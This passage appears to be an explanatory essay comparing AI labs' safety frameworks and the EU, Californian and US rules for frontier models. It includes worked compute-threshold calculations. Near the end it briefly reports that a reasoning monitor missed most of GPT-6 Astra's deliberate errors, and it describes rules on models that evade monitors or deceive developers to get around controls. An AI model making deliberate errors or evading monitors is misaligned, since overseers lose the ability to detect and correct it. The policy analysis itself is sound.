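In his critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz thinks the clause creates good incentives if everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous. A reckless company would gain less from going first, because others could follow and OpenAI would draw attention to the company's behavior. But he worries that two companies could each call the other reckless, or that OpenAI could use a competitor that is far behind as an excuse. He wants OpenAI to name the other company and explain what that company did. He also suggests that a trusted third party confirm that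 OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and has clearly stronger protections.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require OpenAI to say so publicly when this affects the group's judgment.

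### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

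Williams and Freund explain that before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started from a high level of protection for future models and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and adds protections if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by the most capable governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

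Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

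An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The table adds a fourth, which the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; delay if necessary while it believes it has a significant lead |
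| All close rivals are careful | Strong evidence that each can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction; delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival is careless | None specified | None specified |

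The first two commitments apply only to models past the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the fourth situation the most likely and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision open.

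### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the 2025 version of its framework. It recommended some of its measures to the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions for relaxing a safeguard.

Under Meta's 2025 test, a model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which it can hardly do if competitors' models already offer the same help. xAI sets a fixed limit on how often a model may answer restricted requests, so a rival's behavior does not change whether a model meets it.

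OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of the problem with Meta's wording by comparing some abilities with a fixed point in the past. If they compared each new model with the latest ones, each step would look harmless even as the danger steadily increased. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

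### How three small risks make a large one

Marginal risk analysis estimates how much danger a company's model adds to what other models already pose. Each company can do this honestly and still leave out most of the risk that the companies create together. In a hypothetical example, three firms each have a model that could help someone make a weapon, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends on how many of those models are sold with weak safeguards.

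| Models on sale | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Increase from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | |
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

The first model adds most of the risk because an attacker needs only one. Once all three are on sale, each firm can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. These reductions total 0.6 points, but the three firms have together raised the risk by 4.7 points, so 4.1 points are missing from their separate analyses.

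The first firm to release its model can call its contribution to the risk small only if it predicts that the other two will release theirs anyway. If all three firms reason this way, their predictions come true, even though each might have held back if it had expected the others to do the same. OpenAI's clause guards against this because it applies only after a rival has acted. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so it has to judge which of its rivals' actions it could still influence.

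Anthropic adds requirements if it goes ahead partly on the grounds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk. In its Risk Report, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the two executives who always do.

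Mowshowitz would require the wider approval for any substantial increase in capability, which would be simpler because nobody would have to decide whether the comparison with rivals had played a major role. But requiring approval more often would not by itself solve the problem in the example, since a board that checked any one firm's figure of 0.2 points would find it correct. The board would also need to know how much the risk would fall if all three firms held back. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

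### The case for conditional commitments

The invented figures also support Anthropic's argument. If one firm withdraws its model alone, the risk falls only from 5.7% to 5.5%, whereas an agreement among all three would bring it down to 1%. A lone withdrawal could even raise the risk to 5.8% if it ended safety research that had been reducing the risk from the other two models by 0.3 points. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy on similar grounds, saying that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

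Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could fall behind by keeping its promise to pause, keep the promise but use the exception for reckless rivals, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding, or, as they prefer, drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

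Their first reaction was negative, but they came to this view partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards at similar cost, since it could encourage companies to compete on safety. But they think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of capability.

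How much a developer loses to rivals by pausing alone depends heavily on how long it pauses. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI still released Astra in September after pausing in August, though it says the pause hurt its competitive position. A leading company could evidently withstand a pause of a few weeks, but that is little guide to how it would fare in a pause of a year or more, which much stronger security might require.

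### The broken-promise criticism

As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz argues that the company broke a promise people had relied on by abandoning this commitment. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

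The written policy always contained an exception and allowed revisions, so Anthropic can argue that it kept to the text. But Williams and Freund note that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that the company and many of its staff, including himself, made the early commitments sound much firmer than they were, which he calls poor judgment. The criticism is therefore fair even if the new policy is better.

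Mowshowitz himself thinks it was right to announce the change early instead of waiting until a promise became inconvenient. But he argues that a company should still lose some trust for such a change, because otherwise nobody has a reason to believe its next promise. This matters particularly for the appendix, because Anthropic hopes that its promise to match careful rivals will encourage them to be careful, and that works only if they expect it to keep its word when doing so is against its interests.

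He also fears that the policy will help create the race it describes. When the company best known for caution declares that it cannot hold back alone, others may become less willing to accept the disadvantages of caution. Williams and Freund share this concern and worry that other developers will weaken their commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. They also think a pause might have prompted governments to act, but that a report admitting a high risk and then justifying a release would not. They believe Anthropic's argument implies that it should campaign harder for regulation.

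Chris Painter of METR raised a more practical concern. Under the old policy, a particular ability was meant to trigger a warning. Without such a fixed point, he said, danger could increase gradually, and there might never be a single moment when everyone recognizes the need to stop.

### Whether a company can know that it leads

Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Public benchmarks mostly cover models that competitors have released, and leave out internal models such as Anthropic's own Model 2. Anthropic somewhat overestimated its lead in hacking capabilities when it launched Project Glasswing.

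The appendix's evidence requirements make this uncertainty more important. Anthropic's strictest commitment applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is almost impossible to get about secret projects. The commitment that applies when rivals are careful requires strong evidence about all of them. If there are five rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8^5). In both cases, Anthropic is not obliged to delay if it lacks the evidence. It could reverse this by assuming that it leads unless it has good evidence of a comparable model elsewhere.

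Companies could also reduce the uncertainty by telling one another more. In September 2026, Altman suggested that a coordinated safety plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a body to set industry standards, according to a Chinese news report that cites The Information (李, *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*). Altman wanted the companies to begin without waiting for the US government.

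On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold. They would first have to show that people could monitor the model well enough. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be sufficient.

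To help developers compare their progress, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, a model's prediction error. At a perplexity of 10, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If every developer reported this figure for the same text, including for unreleased models, each could better judge whether it was ahead. The figure would still not capture gains from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests.

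## What governments ask about planned models

OpenAI's proposal to compare perplexity depends on companies volunteering figures about unreleased models. European Union law already requires developers to report another figure, the computing power used in a large training run, often before the run has finished. California also regulates developers based on computing power but asks for much less information in advance. In 2026, the US federal government relied on voluntary testing and, in one case, export controls.

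### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations in total. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this level or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The rules cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

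In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate a planned model's total training compute before the large pretraining run begins, because developers allocate computing power in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep tracking the compute they use, because later training could push the model over the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

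One way to make the estimate is to count chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the most operations each chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieve. For many large language models, developers can instead use C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The developer must believe its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

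The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as well as the computing power used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the new one learns. A small model can therefore gain much of a very large model's ability while its own total stays below 10^25.

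A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores as evidence, such as those based on scaling laws, which gives the developer a reason to forecast low scores. The Commission guards against this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It also does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

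### Forecasting the next risk tier

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks signatories to define measurable tiers of dangerous ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached by any of their existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

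A signatory might give a 20% chance of reaching the next hacking tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year. Someone could later check how accurate that forecast was, which nobody can do with OpenAI's 2025 warnings about biology and hacking. But signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and only have to publish summaries.

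Under the chapter, forecasts also affect decisions about individual models. Signatories must act if they can foresee that a model's risk will soon become unacceptable, whereas OpenAI's own rule on halting development applies only once a model has reached Critical. Signatories' safety margins must allow for improvements after testing and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company that has underestimated its models before should leave a larger margin. When signatories release a model, they must tell the AI Office how they plan to develop it over the next six months and how its successors may differ.

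These forecasts are useful only if someone at the AI Office can judge them. The experts who led drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that the office had talented staff but too few, and that no one was assigned to follow frontier developments. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a recall and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

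### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and includes computing used for reinforcement learning in the total. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies don't have to notify the state of a planned training run or forecast what it will produce.

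California's law requires the developers it covers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the use of models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could give the state some information about models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The public cannot see them because the law exempts them from the state's public records act.

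California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An attack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage would generally count as such an incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk. California's rule might therefore not cover a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, while the EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their model.

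California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The state can therefore enforce a company's promises, but the company can rewrite them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also tiny for a frontier developer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million about every 27 minutes on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

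New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually requires. Both state laws could lose force under a bipartisan federal draft bill from June 2026, which would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

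### One planned run under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans a model for sale in Europe and California and follows the EU's Code. It will pretrain the model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that:

C = 20,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25

The second formula gives the same result for a model with 800 billion parameters and 14.4 trillion training tokens. The company then plans 80 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips, which run at only 30% of their maximum speed in this phase. This training adds about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

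This is eleven times the EU level, so the company has to notify the Commission even if its estimate is 30% too high. The run will pass 10^25 operations on day 15 of pretraining, but the two-week deadline for notifying starts earlier because the company knows in advance that it will.

The result for California is less certain, because an estimate that is 30% too high would put the true total at about 0.77 × 10^26, below the state's threshold. The total also reaches 10^26 only when reinforcement learning is added to pretraining. If the company plans both phases from the start, it becomes a frontier developer when pretraining begins. If it decides to add reinforcement learning later, the law may not apply until the model is nearly finished.

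| Stage | EU, under the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimate computing power; notify within two weeks of knowing it will exceed 10^25 | No notice required |
| Training | Adopt a framework with timeline estimates within four weeks of notifying; run lighter tests at chosen points | Publish and follow a framework |
| Internal use | Continue to assess and reduce risk | Send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
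| Release | Complete a full risk assessment and report to the AI Office | Publish a report that summarizes the risk assessments |
| After release | Update the report at least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable, with some exceptions | Review the framework every year |
| Serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

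### How OpenAI applies these laws

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. It is the company's official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) described the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, the new document has three tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical. The new document also adds tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as a separate area. A model reaches the second of these if it performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most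 of the model's deliberate errors, which is relevant to the evasion criterion. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

The voluntary framework is broader because it applies regardless of how much computing power a model used and requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. The legal framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only "in some cases", when they might get around oversight. It allows development to continue if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it omits the voluntary framework's rule that OpenAI must halt work on a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

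California can penalize a company for violating its official framework, but OpenAI's halt rule is not in that document. If OpenAI ignored the rule, it would break a public promise but perhaps not the law. California also prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might cover some cases. OpenAI could remove the doubt by copying the rule into its official framework.

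The document also contains no estimate of when OpenAI will reach the next tier, though the full version that the AI Office receives may include one. The format allows companies to publish such estimates, and METR (2025) included a section for them in its sample framework based on the Code.

### Early access for the US government

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's lead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier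 models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. For example, partners received Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, so a 30-day period would have begun on March 8, twelve days after employees started using the model. A 90-day period would have begun in early January, well before internal use.

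PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares the order to the mandatory Biden-era rules that Trump revoked in January 2025, but the two are only partly alike. The Biden order required companies to report on planned training runs above 10^26 operations. The new order concerns models that already exist or are in development, and cooperation is voluntary. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model.

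### The June withdrawal and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. It faced the same restriction as Mythos 5, even though it had safeguards against hacking.

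The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Council on Foreign Relations called the concerns "undefined". According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department never explained the controls. Without an explanation, other developers could not tell which abilities or safeguards might lead to a similar order.

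Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, because a request is harder to refuse when the government has recently shut down a competitor's models. But a formal licensing system would have published criteria and a way to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

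### Computing power or tested ability as a trigger

A company knows approximately how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator can ask questions while there is still time to change the plan. The regulator can also check the figure fairly easily against the company's records, but can't use it to predict whether the model will be good at hacking or biology.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms make training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in 2026. The EU counts raw operations, not the effective compute that some companies once used to schedule tests, so it would not presume that the later model poses systemic risk.

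The level also covers more and more models that are no longer among the best. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the level would spare ordinary models but miss more of the small, efficient ones that are dangerous.

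The US order avoids this problem by testing hacking ability directly, but a test can find only an ability that the model already has. A hacking test also reveals little about other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as a covered frontier model. The EU's Code sensibly combines the two approaches, using computing power to determine when a company must start assessing and forecasting risk, and tested ability to determine which safeguards the model needs.

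Outsiders see little of this information. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it can withhold trade secrets, and companies do not have to publish the computing power they report. The threshold in the US hacking test comes from a classified process, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company planning a model may therefore be unable to predict whether the government will want to see it first.
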